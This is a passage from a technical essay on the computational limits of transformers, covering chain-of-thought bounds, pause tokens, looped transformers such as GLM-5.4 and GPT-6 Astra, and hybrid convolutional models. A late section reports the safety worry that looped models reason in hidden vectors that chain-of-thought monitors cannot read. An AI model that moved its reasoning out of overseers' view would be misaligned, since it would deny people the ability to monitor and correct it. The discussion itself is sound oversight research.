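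The system simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any algorithm described on its tape. The machine has 15 states and two symbols. In state A, for example, it leaves the symbol unchanged and moves right, then goes to state B if the symbol was 0 or stays in state A if it was 1. The model needs to carry out only one such instruction at a time. One state acts the same way on both symbols, so the 30 combinations of state and symbol reduce to 29 cases. Schuurmans ran the model on all 29 and got the right output each time. Because the model always gives the same output for the same prompt, these checks prove that the system can run any algorithm, given enough memory.

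Schuurmans tried several models, and not all of them worked. Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably follow instructions of the form "if, then, else", so the prompts use only "if, then".

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, raise the objection that the pattern-matching program does part of the computation, and they do without the named memory. Their model repeatedly reads the two symbols at the front of a string, adds one or two to the end, and moves forward by one. Hao Wang proved in 1963 that systems of this kind can run any algorithm. With a single prompt, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 correctly applied all 2,027 rules of one such system. The string can outgrow the context window, so software outside the model still has to store it, but that software no longer has to interpret what the model writes.

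### Why universality is a weak property

Lewandowski and colleagues found that a language model doesn't need training to be universal. They first repeated the experiment with Llama 4, a model from Meta, and a smaller system of 1,857 rules. Then they took networks with random weights, kept those weights fixed, and trained only an encoder that turns the system's symbols into inputs for the network and a decoder that turns its outputs back into symbols. Above a certain size, both transformers and recurrent networks with random weights applied all 1,857 rules correctly. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program but does not make it a more powerful computer.

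The result is correct, but it counts against treating universality as a sign of general intelligence. A network with random weights can be universal and still be unable to answer a question or add two numbers on request.

In these demonstrations, people supply the algorithm, and the model only looks up one rule at a time. Flan-U-PaLM uses more than a trillion operations per token to do a lookup that an ordinary processor does in a few. A generally intelligent system would have to devise its own procedure for each new task, one that finishes in a reasonable time. The proofs also depend on every step being correct. The researchers could check this because there were only 29 or 1,857 cases, but nobody can check every prompt a model might receive in ordinary reasoning.

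Universality means that writing more tokens can, in principle, make up for limited depth, which refutes one premise of the argument against transformers. Critics can still argue that the chains of tokens would be too long or that models will not learn to write them.

### How many steps a chain needs

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, prove that some problems need long chains of thought, however well the words are chosen. For parity, which is whether a string has an even number of 1s, the number of written steps has to grow in proportion to the length of the string. The obvious chain, which writes the parity so far after every bit, is therefore as short as possible up to a constant factor.

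The proof covers hard attention and extends Hahn's method, which fixes some input bits so that each vector depends on only a few of the remaining bits. Fixing those few bits as well, for every token in the chain of thought, determines the whole chain and the model's answer. If the chain is much shorter than the input, many bits remain free, and flipping one of them changes the parity but not the answer.

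For any regular language, a hard-attention transformer either needs no chain of thought or needs one that grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. Amiri and colleagues prove similar bounds for multiplying long numbers, finding a median and deciding whether a path joins two points in a network. They also construct chains that are close to the minimum length. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) mentions further lower bounds for specific problems.

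These bounds do not apply to soft attention in general, since Chiang and Cholak's soft-attention transformer recognizes parity without a chain of thought. But such solutions are hard to learn through training. According to earlier work cited by Amiri and colleagues, this is because the weights must be very finely tuned when every bit affects the answer, and a chain of thought makes this problem much less severe.

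Their own experiment suggests that real chains can be somewhat shorter than the obvious one. They trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and let them write only every second running result, or every third, and so on. The models succeeded as long as they wrote at least about every third result, or roughly 170 tokens for 500 bits. But the chain still doubles in length when the problem does.

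### Whether a model can learn chains that work at any length

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a model trained on short chains will keep working on longer ones. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove that with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, the chains guaranteed to extend to greater lengths solve only problems in TC0, just like a single pass.

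The theorem concerns an idealized learner that is given correct chains of up to *n* tokens and chooses the simplest transformer that reproduces all of them. The transformer must treat positions according to their distance from each other, and beyond some limit it must treat all distances the same. The theorem addresses whether the chosen transformer also continues longer texts correctly.

Earlier researchers had proved that the idealized learner succeeds on texts longer than those it trained on if the task can be written as a program in C-RASP, a small language that counts tokens and compares the counts. Kraus and colleagues show that if a C-RASP program can write a chain of thought that solves a yes-or-no problem, TC0 circuits can solve that problem too. If tracking five cups lies outside TC0, as most theorists believe, no such program exists for it. They infer that the learner would then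 keep failing on sufficiently longer tests, however long its training texts become.

Two operations cause the difficulty. One is copying arbitrary text, because repeated passages make it hard to tell where to continue. The other is finding the latest of several matching entries, which the Turing machine simulation requires at every step.

Kraus and colleagues propose a remedy for each problem. They give each cell of the tape a token that labels no other cell, so the model can refer to a cell without relying on its position in the text. They also have the log record changes in value instead of the values themselves. Suppose the log for cell 7 contains the changes 0 to 1, 1 to 0, and 0 to 1. There are two changes to 1 and only one from 1, so the cell now holds a 1. The model can work this out by counting, without finding the latest entry.

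With both remedies, the idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine on inputs of any length. The chain grows in proportion to the machine's running time plus the length of the input. The vocabulary must also grow, because larger problems need more signposts. In each training example, the signposts start from a random number, so that the model also learns to use those needed only for longer problems.

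A similar change of format helps with parity. For the string 1101, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd" and stops when it has written one more token than there are 1s. The last token, "odd", is the answer. The model only has to compare two counts, not find its place in the string.

Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on inputs of up to length 30 and tested them on inputs of up to length 60. For parity, the new format worked at twice the training length, while an ordinary chain failed. For the cups, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved the results further. In three existing models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, prompts that used ordinary numbers as signposts generally improved accuracy on the cups and on logical formulas, especially for longer inputs.

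The theorem is weaker evidence against long reasoning than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee that a model will work on texts much longer than those it was trained on, but a model trained on chains of 100,000 tokens may work well at that length. Real training also differs from the theorem's idealized learner. Every model has a limited context window, so half as many signposts as the window has tokens are enough. Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy is hard to apply to everyday problems, where it is unclear what the "cells" would be.

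An outside memory gets around the same obstacles differently. In Schuurmans's system, each cell has its own number, and a new value replaces the old one. The software returns the current value, so the model doesn't have to search a long log for it. Computer files and numbered notes work the same way.

### Pause tokens add width without depth

Some researchers add pause tokens, meaningless fillers such as dots, to let a model do more computation before it answers. Like prompt tokens, these don't carry results from the top layer back to the bottom, so they don't add depth to the computation.

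Pause tokens give the network extra positions where it can compute in parallel. London and Kanade (2025) use them to simulate circuits in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*. Some of the tokens stand for gates and others for the wires between them. One transformer layer copies the outputs of earlier gates to the wires, and the next combines them at the gates, so each level of the circuit takes two layers. More pause tokens allow more gates per level, but the number of layers still limits the number of levels.

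They prove that with a polynomial number of pause tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in AC0 if their precision is fixed, and exactly those in TC0 if it grows with log *n*. For fixed precision, they also prove that transformers without pause tokens are weaker, at least when each input length may have its own model. Pause tokens can therefore bring a model up to the limit of a single pass but not past it. Written steps can take it further if TC0 is smaller than P.

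Experiments on parity are consistent with this. London and Kanade report that two-layer transformers learned the task with pause tokens and appeared unable to learn it without them. Parity is in TC0, so extra width is enough in principle to compute it. But Amiri and colleagues found that on longer strings, rows of dots helped much less than writing out running results, even when there were many more dots than input bits.

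### The time a 10,000-token chain takes

In the 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, a chain of 10,000 tokens allows up to about 800,000 layers of computation in sequence. The table gives the minimum time this extra depth takes for one user, based on the memory arithmetic.

| Hardware and methods | Time per token | Time for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth of one H100 | 42 ms | 7 minutes |
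| Eight H100s, ignoring communication | 5.2 ms | 52 seconds |
| One chip with HBM4 memory | 7.8 ms | 78 seconds |
| HBM4, 4-bit weights and speculative decoding | 0.6 ms | 6 seconds |

At this length, the KV cache grows to 3.3 GB, and reading it adds only about five seconds to the seven minutes.

By comparison, an H100 has enough arithmetic capacity to process a prompt of 10,000 tokens in about 1.4 seconds, and it could process 10,000 pause tokens just as fast. Writing 10,000 tokens takes about 300 times as long as reading them because the model must write them one at a time. A single pass can therefore be the better choice when the model has enough layers. Tracking 1,024 moves of the cups takes 43 seconds if the model writes one token per move, but the 45-layer construction does it in one pass.

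For much longer chains, reading the cache takes longer than reading the weights. Suppose a model works out 1,000 steps of Rule 110 for a row of 1,000 cells and writes one token per cell, or a million tokens in total. Reading the weights takes almost 12 hours at the H100's bandwidth. The cache grows to 328 GB, and reading it adds nearly 14 hours, for a total of about 25. If scaffolding gives the model only the previous row each time, the cache stays small and the total falls to about 12 hours.

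An ordinary processor can do the same million updates in a small fraction of a second. A model with access to a computer can therefore write a short program, using perhaps a few hundred tokens, and run it. This works when the procedure is simple enough to program. If each step needs the model's own judgement, it still takes at least one more pass, and a 10,000-token chain takes from several seconds to several minutes.

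## The view that depth should be built into the model

Writing out intermediate steps makes a model's computation deeper, but every step takes another forward pass and carries forward only one token's worth of information. Some researchers would rather let the model compute for longer before it writes anything. They usually do this with a looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers several times. Thinking Machines Lab and Z.ai both launched looped models in November 2026, and according to an earlier press report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was one too.

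### Twenty-two layers, applied twice

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, has about the simplest loop possible. Its 22 layers have 3 billion parameters between them. A token's vector goes through all 22, returns to the first layer and goes through all 22 again, and only then does the model predict the next token. Each trip through the repeated layers is a round, so one forward pass of this model has two rounds. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, measures the depth of such models with a simple formula:

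layer applications = layers before the loop + (layers in the loop × rounds) + layers after the loop

For Nanbeige4.2-3B this gives 0 + 22 × 2 + 0 = 44. The table compares it with a model that runs the same 22 layers once and with an ordinary model that has 44 separate layers of the same size. The figures assume 16-bit numbers and leave out the embeddings and the scoring of earlier tokens.

| | 22 layers, one round | 22 layers, two rounds | 44 separate layers |
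|---|---|---|---|
| Layer applications per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |
| Stored weights | 6 GB | 6 GB | 12 GB |
| Operations per token | 6 billion | 12 billion | 12 billion |
| Layers' keys and values cached per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |
| Weights read per token for one user | 6 GB | 12 GB | 12 GB |

Looping takes half the storage of 44 separate layers, which helps when a model has to fit into a small memory, but it saves nothing else. The chip has to read the weights from memory again in the second round because one layer takes up about 270 MB and the H100's on-chip cache holds only 50 MB. At the H100's memory bandwidth, the second round raises the minimum time per token from 1.8 to 3.6 milliseconds. Looping therefore doesn't reduce the memory traffic that worries Dettmers.

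By the same figures, a second round for one user needs about as many weight reads, operations and cache entries as writing one more chain-of-thought token with the unlooped model. Both add 22 layers to the longest path, but a round passes on the whole vector, while a written token passes on fewer than 20 bits.

A second round also passes the prompt through more layers, which writing more tokens cannot do. In the three-layer example, token C could never use B3, the top layer's result for token B. With two rounds, C can use B3 from the start of its second round, and the longest path doubles from three layers to six. The chip can run the extra round for all the prompt's tokens at once. For a 10,000-token prompt, an H100 at full arithmetic speed would take about 0.06 seconds to run Nanbeige4.2-3B's second round.

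### How many rounds the theory asks for

A transformer that loops a fixed number of times is still in TC0. Two rounds of 22 layers are 44 layers, however long the text is, so the theorems about a single forward pass still apply. Looping matters in theory because the number of rounds can grow with the problem while the weights stay the same. For example, tracking five cups through *n* moves takes a number of layers proportional to log *n*, and a looped model could run more rounds for a longer list of moves.

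In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal determined which problems such a model can solve when it also gets padding, meaning filler tokens like the pause tokens described earlier. In their setup, the padding may grow as any fixed power of the input length *n*, and the number of rounds grows as (log *n*)ᵈ. The model can then solve exactly the problems that polynomial-size circuits with majority gates can solve in depth proportional to (log *n*)ᵈ. These problems form the class TC0 when *d* = 0, and allowing any fixed *d* gives all of NC. Padding corresponds to the circuit's width and rounds to its depth. For an input of a million tokens, log₂ *n* is about 20, so *d* = 1 means some multiple of 20 rounds and *d* = 2 some multiple of 400.

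P-complete problems still need more rounds than that, unless NC equals P. A loop takes on the order of a thousand rounds to evaluate a circuit with a thousand levels, and the computation is as sequential as a written chain of thought.

Kevin Xu and Issei Sato compared hidden rounds with written steps in a 2026 paper. A round updates the vectors at every position, whereas a written step adds a single token, so a loop does more per step on problems that split into parallel parts. One such problem is determining whether one-way links lead from one point of a network to another. The doubling method solves it in about log *n* rounds, while the chain-of-thought construction described earlier writes about *n*² tokens. When *n* is 1,000, the doubling method needs about ten rounds, compared with up to a million tokens for the chain of thought.

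Written steps have a different advantage, which is randomness. Software usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so repeated runs can estimate quantities that nobody knows how to compute exactly in a reasonable time, such as the number of solutions to certain logical formulas. Xu and Sato show how a chain of thought can use this randomness, while the loops they study make no random choices. A designer could also feed random numbers into a loop, so the advantage is not really specific to written reasoning.

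More rounds are not a full substitute for written text, which accumulates, because each round overwrites the vectors of the round before. A loop that keeps a vector for every position of a long input still has plenty of working memory, but some designs carry only a few vectors between rounds. An ordinary computer can reproduce the whole computation of such a design with little more memory than those vectors occupy, by rereading the input whenever it needs to. Theorists doubt that so little memory is enough for every problem in P.

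### Passing hidden states from one token to the next

In an ordinary loop, each new token starts again from its embedding. Another family of designs carries the model's internal state forward. Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta published in December 2024, feeds the top layer's output vector back in at the bottom as the next input for some steps, instead of choosing a token. In the three-layer example, C3 would take the place of D0. After several of these hidden steps, the model goes back to writing text. A hidden step adds as many layers to the longest path as a written token does, but it passes on a whole vector instead of a single token.

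The drawback is that training can't process hidden steps in parallel, because each step depends on the result of the one before. Coconut starts training with written reasoning and replaces it with hidden steps in stages. In a small model, it did better than written reasoning on a logic task that requires searching among several routes, but worse on grade-school mathematics.

In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, Yifan Zhang (2026) proposes carrying the state through the prompt as well. An encoder reads known tokens in parallel and stores keys and values for the whole text. A decoder then combines each token with its own final vector from the previous token. If the decoder has 10 layers, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a path of 10,000 layers running through it. Each token still goes through only 10 decoder layers, but the decoder has to process the tokens in order. Zhang writes that gains in reasoning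 and efficiency "remain to be established", so the design does not yet count as evidence.

There is more evidence for a compromise between the two approaches. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Xiang Bai, 2026) describes a model in which each round starts again from the token's embedding and reads the keys and values that earlier tokens stored in the previous round. Because a round doesn't depend on the same token's previous round, the model can decode each token in a single pass through its layers, and depth builds up from token to token through the cache. A model of this family with about 113 million parameters took 997 milliseconds in a speed test, against 1,001 for OLMo3, an ordinary transformer.

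In a larger test with 700 million parameters, OLMo3 needed 1.7 times as many training tokens as Bai's model to predict text equally well. The saving in computation was smaller than the saving in data, because the extra rounds require more computation per token.

### From the Universal Transformer to commercial models

Looping is nearly as old as the transformer. The Universal Transformer of 2018 applied the same layer repeatedly and could stop after a different number of rounds at each position. Most large models still used separate layers, and looping attracted wide interest again only in 2025.

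Huginn, a research model from early 2025, has 3.5 billion parameters and repeats a core of four layers. Its developers randomly varied the number of rounds during training so that users can choose how long the model computes. Mixture-of-Recursions, also from 2025, has a router that gives each token its own number of rounds. In October, ByteDance released Ouro, which runs all its layers up to four times and has a learned gate that estimates after each round whether to stop. Raschka notes that Ouro's published code always computes all four rounds and then selects a result, so the gate saves no work in that version.

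| Model | Before the loop | Repeated layers × rounds | After the loop | Layer applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, at 32 rounds | 2 | 4 × 32 | 2 | 132 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 0 | 48 × 4 | 0 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 0 | 22 × 2 | 0 | 44 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 6 | 12 × 3 | 6 | 48 |
| GLM-5.4 | 26 | 28 × 2 | 24 | 106 |

The two newest models repeat only their middle layers. In small models this works better than repeating all the layers, possibly because the first layers specialize in turning tokens into an internal representation and the last ones in turning that representation into a prediction.

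Routers and exit gates directly address LeCun's complaint, since they let a model take more sequential steps on a harder token. The 2026 models in the table, Nanbeige4.2-3B, Inkling 2 Mini and GLM-5.4, don't have them, so they run the same number of rounds for a comma as for the answer to a hard sum. They aren't unusually deep either, since even GLM-5.4, with 106 layer applications, is only slightly deeper than GPT-3.

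### What extra rounds improve

Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines Lab released on 20 November 2026, is a mixture-of-experts model with 26.4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) gives 3.4 billion active parameters per token but 5.4 billion "weight activations", because the chip uses the middle layers' weights three times. The chip reads those weights from memory each time, so the larger figure limits the speed. With 16-bit weights and memory that delivers 614 GB per second, the limit is about 57 tokens per second, compared with about 90 if the chip read each active weight only once.

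Alongside it, the company published a research model whose number of rounds can vary, so one can change the depth without changing the weights. More rounds improved its scores on tests with long texts. On a test of serial reasoning, scores kept rising up to ten rounds, twice as many as in training. Tests of factual knowledge showed no such improvement, as one would expect, since another round adds no parameters in which to store facts. Thinking Machines Lab makes up for this by having the model search for information. These results could overstate the benefit of looping, because a model trained to use several rounds may do worse with one round than a model built for one.

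An independent test, Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), puts the model level with Qwen3.8 27B on a general index. Inkling 2 Mini took 9 minutes per task, compared with Qwen's 38, and used about 2.8 times less computation, although it wrote about 38 percent more tokens. The comparison is weak evidence about looping, because Qwen uses all its 27 billion parameters for every token and the saving could come largely from Inkling's mixture of experts. Thinking Machines Lab says that looping lets the model reach answers in fewer tokens. That may be true compared with the same model without loops, but Inkling needed more tokens than Qwen.

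### GLM-5.4 and the 30-billion-parameter test

Z.ai, a Chinese company, announced GLM-5.4 three days later. It has 750 billion parameters, and 28 of its 78 layers run twice. Z.ai said in its announcement that this loop gives "a deeper network without increasing the parameter count" (quoted in Simon Willison, *GLM-5.4*, 2026).

Z.ai supported the design with an ablation, an experiment that compares a model with and without one feature. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Andreas Maier, 2026) relays the results from Z.ai's post. The company compared looped and unlooped versions of a 30-billion-parameter model with the same architecture as GLM-5.4's base model. The looped version had the same number of parameters as the unlooped one but received about ten percent more training computation.

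| Test | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 19.17 | 30.42 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 47.58 | 56.26 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 40.33 | 47.67 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 71.65 | 75.05 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 50.20 | 53.47 |

The looped version also wrote 2 to about 15 percent fewer tokens, mainly because its chains of thought were shorter. Z.ai thinks some of the reasoning has moved from the text into the loop. Maier finds this plausible but notes that the additional training could have had other effects.

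This is the best published evidence for looping in a model of commercial design. The gains are largest in mathematics and smaller on MMLU-Pro, the test that depends most on knowledge, which matches the pattern in Thinking Machines Lab's research model. But the comparison matches the models on parameters and not on computation. In GLM-5.4, repeating 28 of 78 layers adds about 36 percent to the layer computation for each token. If the smaller model loops a similar share, answers that are at most 15 percent shorter do not offset the added computation. A fairer test would use an unlooped model that spends the same extra computation on more layers or more training text, and Z.ai reports no such test.

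Z.ai published no benchmark scores for GLM-5.4 itself. It says the model is comparable to models with two to three trillion parameters, and that it tested the loop at 1, 4, 30 and 750 billion parameters, but it gave numbers only for 30 billion. The only result for the full model is a chart in the developer documentation, which shows GLM-5.4 beating its predecessor, GLM-5.3, in 51.1 percent of comparisons, tying in 25.7 percent and losing in 23.1 percent. The chart doesn't identify the tasks or the judge. Z.ai is withholding the weights until it finishes what it calls "safety hardening", so outsiders cannot yet switch the loop off and measure the difference.

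GLM-5.4 still reasons at length in text despite looping. Z.ai says the model tends towards "marathon thinking", with long stretches of reflection and self-correction. In early outside tests of programming, it took about four times as long as a competing model at its highest effort setting. Z.ai next plans to vary the number of rounds, using more for harder tokens.

### GPT-6 Astra

The Information reported on 1 September 2026 that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in GPT-6 Astra. Its source was an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. According to Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Pachocki replied with the comparison mentioned earlier, that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He did not deny that the model is recurrent, and OpenAI gave no further detail when Hashim asked.

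If the statement is right, Astra's loop is short. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count, but if it were 100, Astra could have at most about 200 layer applications, roughly as many as Ouro. However, Pachocki did not say how OpenAI counts depth, and a count for one forward pass can miss depth that builds up through the cache from one token to the next.

Some people credited the loop with Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 percent. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent. No public evidence links this gain to looping. OpenAI attributes the model to years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and it has published no version of Astra without the loop for comparison.

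The pattern of results also suggests other causes. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, observes that Astra's lead is much smaller on broader indexes of coding and general ability. A deeper network ought to help with programming too, so a jump confined largely to one test suggests a more specific cause. Raschka finds Astra strongest at using software through its graphical interface, and cites reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Mac computers to train models with reinforcement learning. Practice at acting on a screen and learning from the results could plausibly help with unfamiliar games. The software that connects a model to a test can also change its scores.

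The gains are much smaller where developers have measured looping separately. GLM's ablation shows a gain of 3 to 11 points. Looping may well have contributed to Astra's score, perhaps in combination with the new training, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

### Training a loop from scratch or adding one later

Developers disagree about when to introduce the loop. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the technical report from Boss Zhipin's Nanbeige LLM Lab, reports that training a looped model from the start worked significantly better than adding the loop to a finished one. Z.ai instead converted its finished GLM-5 into the looped GLM-5.4 through further training, because looped models trained from scratch had tended to fall behind ordinary models with the same training budget.

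These findings are compatible. Nanbeige compared two ways of making a looped model, while Z.ai was worried that a looped model would perform worse than one without a loop. Early in training, a model may benefit more from seeing more text than from processing each token twice. A company that already owns a trained model with hundreds of billions of parameters also has a strong reason to convert it into a looped model.

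The base model of Nanbeige4.2-3B scores 53.3 on GPQA, against 36.2 for its predecessor, Nanbeige4-3B. These scores don't show how much the loop helps, because the lab changed the training text along with the architecture. It trained the new model on 28 trillion tokens, with a larger share of mathematics and code.

### Why most loops stop after two or three rounds

The Nanbeige lab found that two rounds gave the best compromise. More rounds brought only marginal improvement, slowed training substantially and made it less stable. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mixture-of-experts models the gains from extra rounds shrink quickly and can turn into losses, and it gives two reasons. Every layer adds its result to the vector it received, so the numbers in the vector spread out further with each round and the computation becomes unstable. The routers also tend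 to send a token to the same experts in every round, so the model repeats much of its earlier work.

Their remedy, LOOM, scales down each layer's addition, feeds the original embedding back in at the start of every round, and gives each round its own routers. Z.ai met the first problem when it converted GLM-5, because the later layers received larger numbers than any they had received in training. GLM-5.4 therefore has a gate that sets how much of the new result to keep for each token and round. After training, the gate kept only part of the first round's result and all of the second's.

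Long loops can also undo correct work, which Shiwei Liu (2026) calls latent overthinking in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*. In puzzles, later rounds overwrote correct deductions and sometimes undid a finished solution, and the model then had to recover from a damaged state. This resembles LeCun's worry that errors build up from token to token, except that here they build up inside the vectors.

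Liu's remedy, a connection called InfiLoop, keeps a running summary of the states from earlier rounds, weighted by content and age. It also learns how much of each new update to accept, so a doubtful update changes little and earlier results survive. The summary's memory use doesn't grow with the number of rounds. With 7 million parameters, the model solved 97.9 percent of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, and its results kept improving beyond 20,000 effective steps.

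So looping need not cause degradation. However, Sudoku is a favourable case because the whole problem fits on a board of 81 cells, the rules never change, and a correct solution is a natural place to stop. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of varied visual puzzles, the same method reached 13.6 percent with two attempts per puzzle. No one has yet shown a language model that benefits from thousands of rounds.

### The cost of remembering every round

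Each round produces its own keys and values, so looping can make the KV cache very large for the size of the model. Raschka calculates that Ouro 2.6B, with its standard code, needs 1.5 MiB of cache per token, almost five times as much as the 70-billion-parameter model discussed earlier. The cache for a text of 100,000 tokens takes up 157 GB, while Ouro's weights take up about 5 GB.

If all rounds could share one cache, most of this overhead would disappear. Ouro's developers reported that the model can decode using only the last round's cache, which cuts cache memory to a quarter with little loss in performance. Nanbeige's developers also tried sharing, but the loop then consistently helped less, so they kept both caches. In GLM-5.4, the second round reuses the entries that the first round selected and adds only its own 128-token window.

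Xuezhe Ma (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, offers an explanation for such differences. Sharing works when a token's state approaches a fixed point, which another round would leave unchanged, because the rounds then store nearly the same things. Training with a fixed number of rounds, as Nanbeige did, does not push the states to settle. In Ma's experiments, sharing failed after such training but worked when the number of rounds varied during training. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with varied rounds matched a fixed-depth model with a full cache while using a cache a third of that size.

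Loops need fewer resources when the state settles at a fixed point, but further rounds then change nothing. That is ideal if the model has already solved the problem. In a long procedure such as Rule 110, the state has to keep changing until the last step, so the savings from sharing would be hard to get.

On small machines, memory use is already a practical problem. John Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, ran the model on a computer with 32 GiB of memory. The longest test prompt it could process in one go had 4,096 tokens. Feeding in the prompt 256 tokens at a time raised this to 11,231. Even then, the model completed only three of ten simple file-handling tasks, and six of the seven failures came from running out of memory. Halloran blames the loop for doubling the memory attention needs, but did not test an unlooped model of the same size, so the loop's share of the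 problem is uncertain.

Compressing a looped model's weights helps twice per token, because the chip reads them twice. The model card for *Nanbeige4.2-3B-NVFP4A16*, one user's 4-bit version, warns that the rounding errors also pass through the layers twice. It reports that summaries remained good but long chains of reasoning broke down. Thinking Machines Lab trained most of Inkling 2 Mini's weights in a 4-bit format to avoid converting a finished model.

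### The objection that hidden steps are harder to read

Some AI safety researchers oppose looping because people can read less of a model's reasoning if more of it takes place inside the vectors. OpenAI has caught misbehaviour during training by reading chains of thought. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the report about Astra, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Pachocki replied that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and cited the comparison with GPT-4 as evidence that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

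Raschka argues that looping does not by itself hide anything, because it adds computation before the next token, as extra layers would, and the model can still write out its reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* also argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model. Thinking Machines Lab's tests support this for small numbers of loops. With more loops, its research model wrote shorter chains of thought, but they stayed legible, and the model showed no greater tendency towards sabotage.

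The argument holds only while loops stay short. The same essay raises the worry that a company could train a model with many loops, run it with few, and raise the number under competitive pressure. Changing the loop count can be as simple as changing one setting, whereas adding layers to an ordinary model requires a new round of training. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want AI companies to disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow, and designed their measure of depth for that purpose.

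## The view that attention should be mixed with convolutional and recurrent layers

Looping adds depth but does not reduce memory traffic. A hybrid architecture replaces some of a transformer's attention layers with convolutional or recurrent layers, which store a fixed amount of data however long the text is. Supporters claim that hybrids read much less memory for each token, and that some can solve problems in one pass that a transformer cannot. Almost every hybrid does reduce memory traffic, but only a few designs expand what one pass can compute, and some of the best-known large hybrids do not.

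### Convolutions over a sequence of tokens

A convolution computes a position's new vector as a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and at earlier ones. The weights depend only on distance, so they are the same throughout the text. If the sum covers three positions (a "kernel size" of 3), the formula is

*z*ₜ = *w*₀*y*ₜ + *w*₁*y*ₜ₋₁ + *w*₂*y*ₜ₋₂

In the versions used here, each of the *d* numbers in the vector has its own three weights. Attention can fetch a particular word from anywhere in the text, but a convolution gives the token two places back the same weight whatever that token is.

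Some designs use kernels as long as the text. In Hyena, published in 2023, a small network computes each kernel weight from the distance between two tokens, so a longer text needs no extra parameters. For a text of *n* tokens, the fast Fourier transform computes the convolution in about *n* log *n* operations, compared with *n*² for attention. Hyena also multiplies the vectors by "gates", numbers computed from the input, which let the layer respond to content. StripedHyena, a 7-billion-parameter model that Together AI released in December 2023, mixes such layers with attention. Evo 2, which reads DNA sequences of up to a million letters, uses a later version of this design.

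With a long convolution kernel, generating each new token requires a sum over all the earlier ones. StripedHyena's developers avoided this sum by rewriting the trained convolution as a recurrence with a small state.

Short convolutions avoid the problem from the start. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), from the company Liquid AI, describes a family of small models for phones and laptops in which most layers are gated convolutions with a kernel size of 3. Each layer turns a token's vector *h* into three vectors, *B*, *C* and *h̃*, and then computes

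*z* = Conv₃(*B* ⊙ *h̃*), output = Linear(*C* ⊙ *z*)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number and Linear is a matrix multiplication. Where *B* is close to zero, the token passes nothing on to its neighbours. Where *C* is close to zero, the position ignores what the convolution has gathered. During decode, the layer only has to keep the last two values of *B* ⊙ *h̃*. Eighteen such layers in a row reach at most 36 tokens back, so the model still needs attention for anything further away.

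### The cache of LFM2.5-8B-A1B

Liquid AI released LFM2.5-8B-A1B in May 2026, a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active for each token. The model card, *LFM2.5 8B A1B*, lists 18 convolutional layers, 6 attention layers and a maximum context of 131,072 tokens. The model's predecessor, LFM2-8B-A1B, has 8 KV heads of dimension 64. If the new model has the same, its KV cache takes 2 × 6 × 8 × 64 × 2 = 12,288 bytes per token at 16 bits.

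The table compares this with a model of the same size that uses attention in all 24 layers. The last two rows add the active weights, stored at 4 bits each.

| | 18 convolutional and 6 attention layers | 24 attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache per token | 12 KB | 49 KB |
| KV cache for 131,072 tokens | 1.6 GB | 6.4 GB |
| Stored inputs of the convolutions | 0.15 MB | None |
| Data read per new token after 1,000 tokens | 0.76 GB | 0.80 GB |
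| Data read per new token after 131,072 tokens | 2.4 GB | 7.2 GB |

The convolutions cut the cache to a quarter of its size. For a short text, this barely reduces memory traffic, because the weights account for nearly all of it. At the maximum length, the hybrid reads a third as much data per token. Its cache still grows with every token, but more slowly.

### LFM2 on a phone

Liquid AI timed its models and several competitors on a Samsung Galaxy S25 phone, with 4-bit weights and one user. The table gives speeds in tokens per second.

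| Model | Reading a 4,000-token prompt | Writing after 1,000 tokens | Writing after 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-2.6B | 116 | 33.8 | 30.0 |
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 76 | 48.6 | 41.9 |
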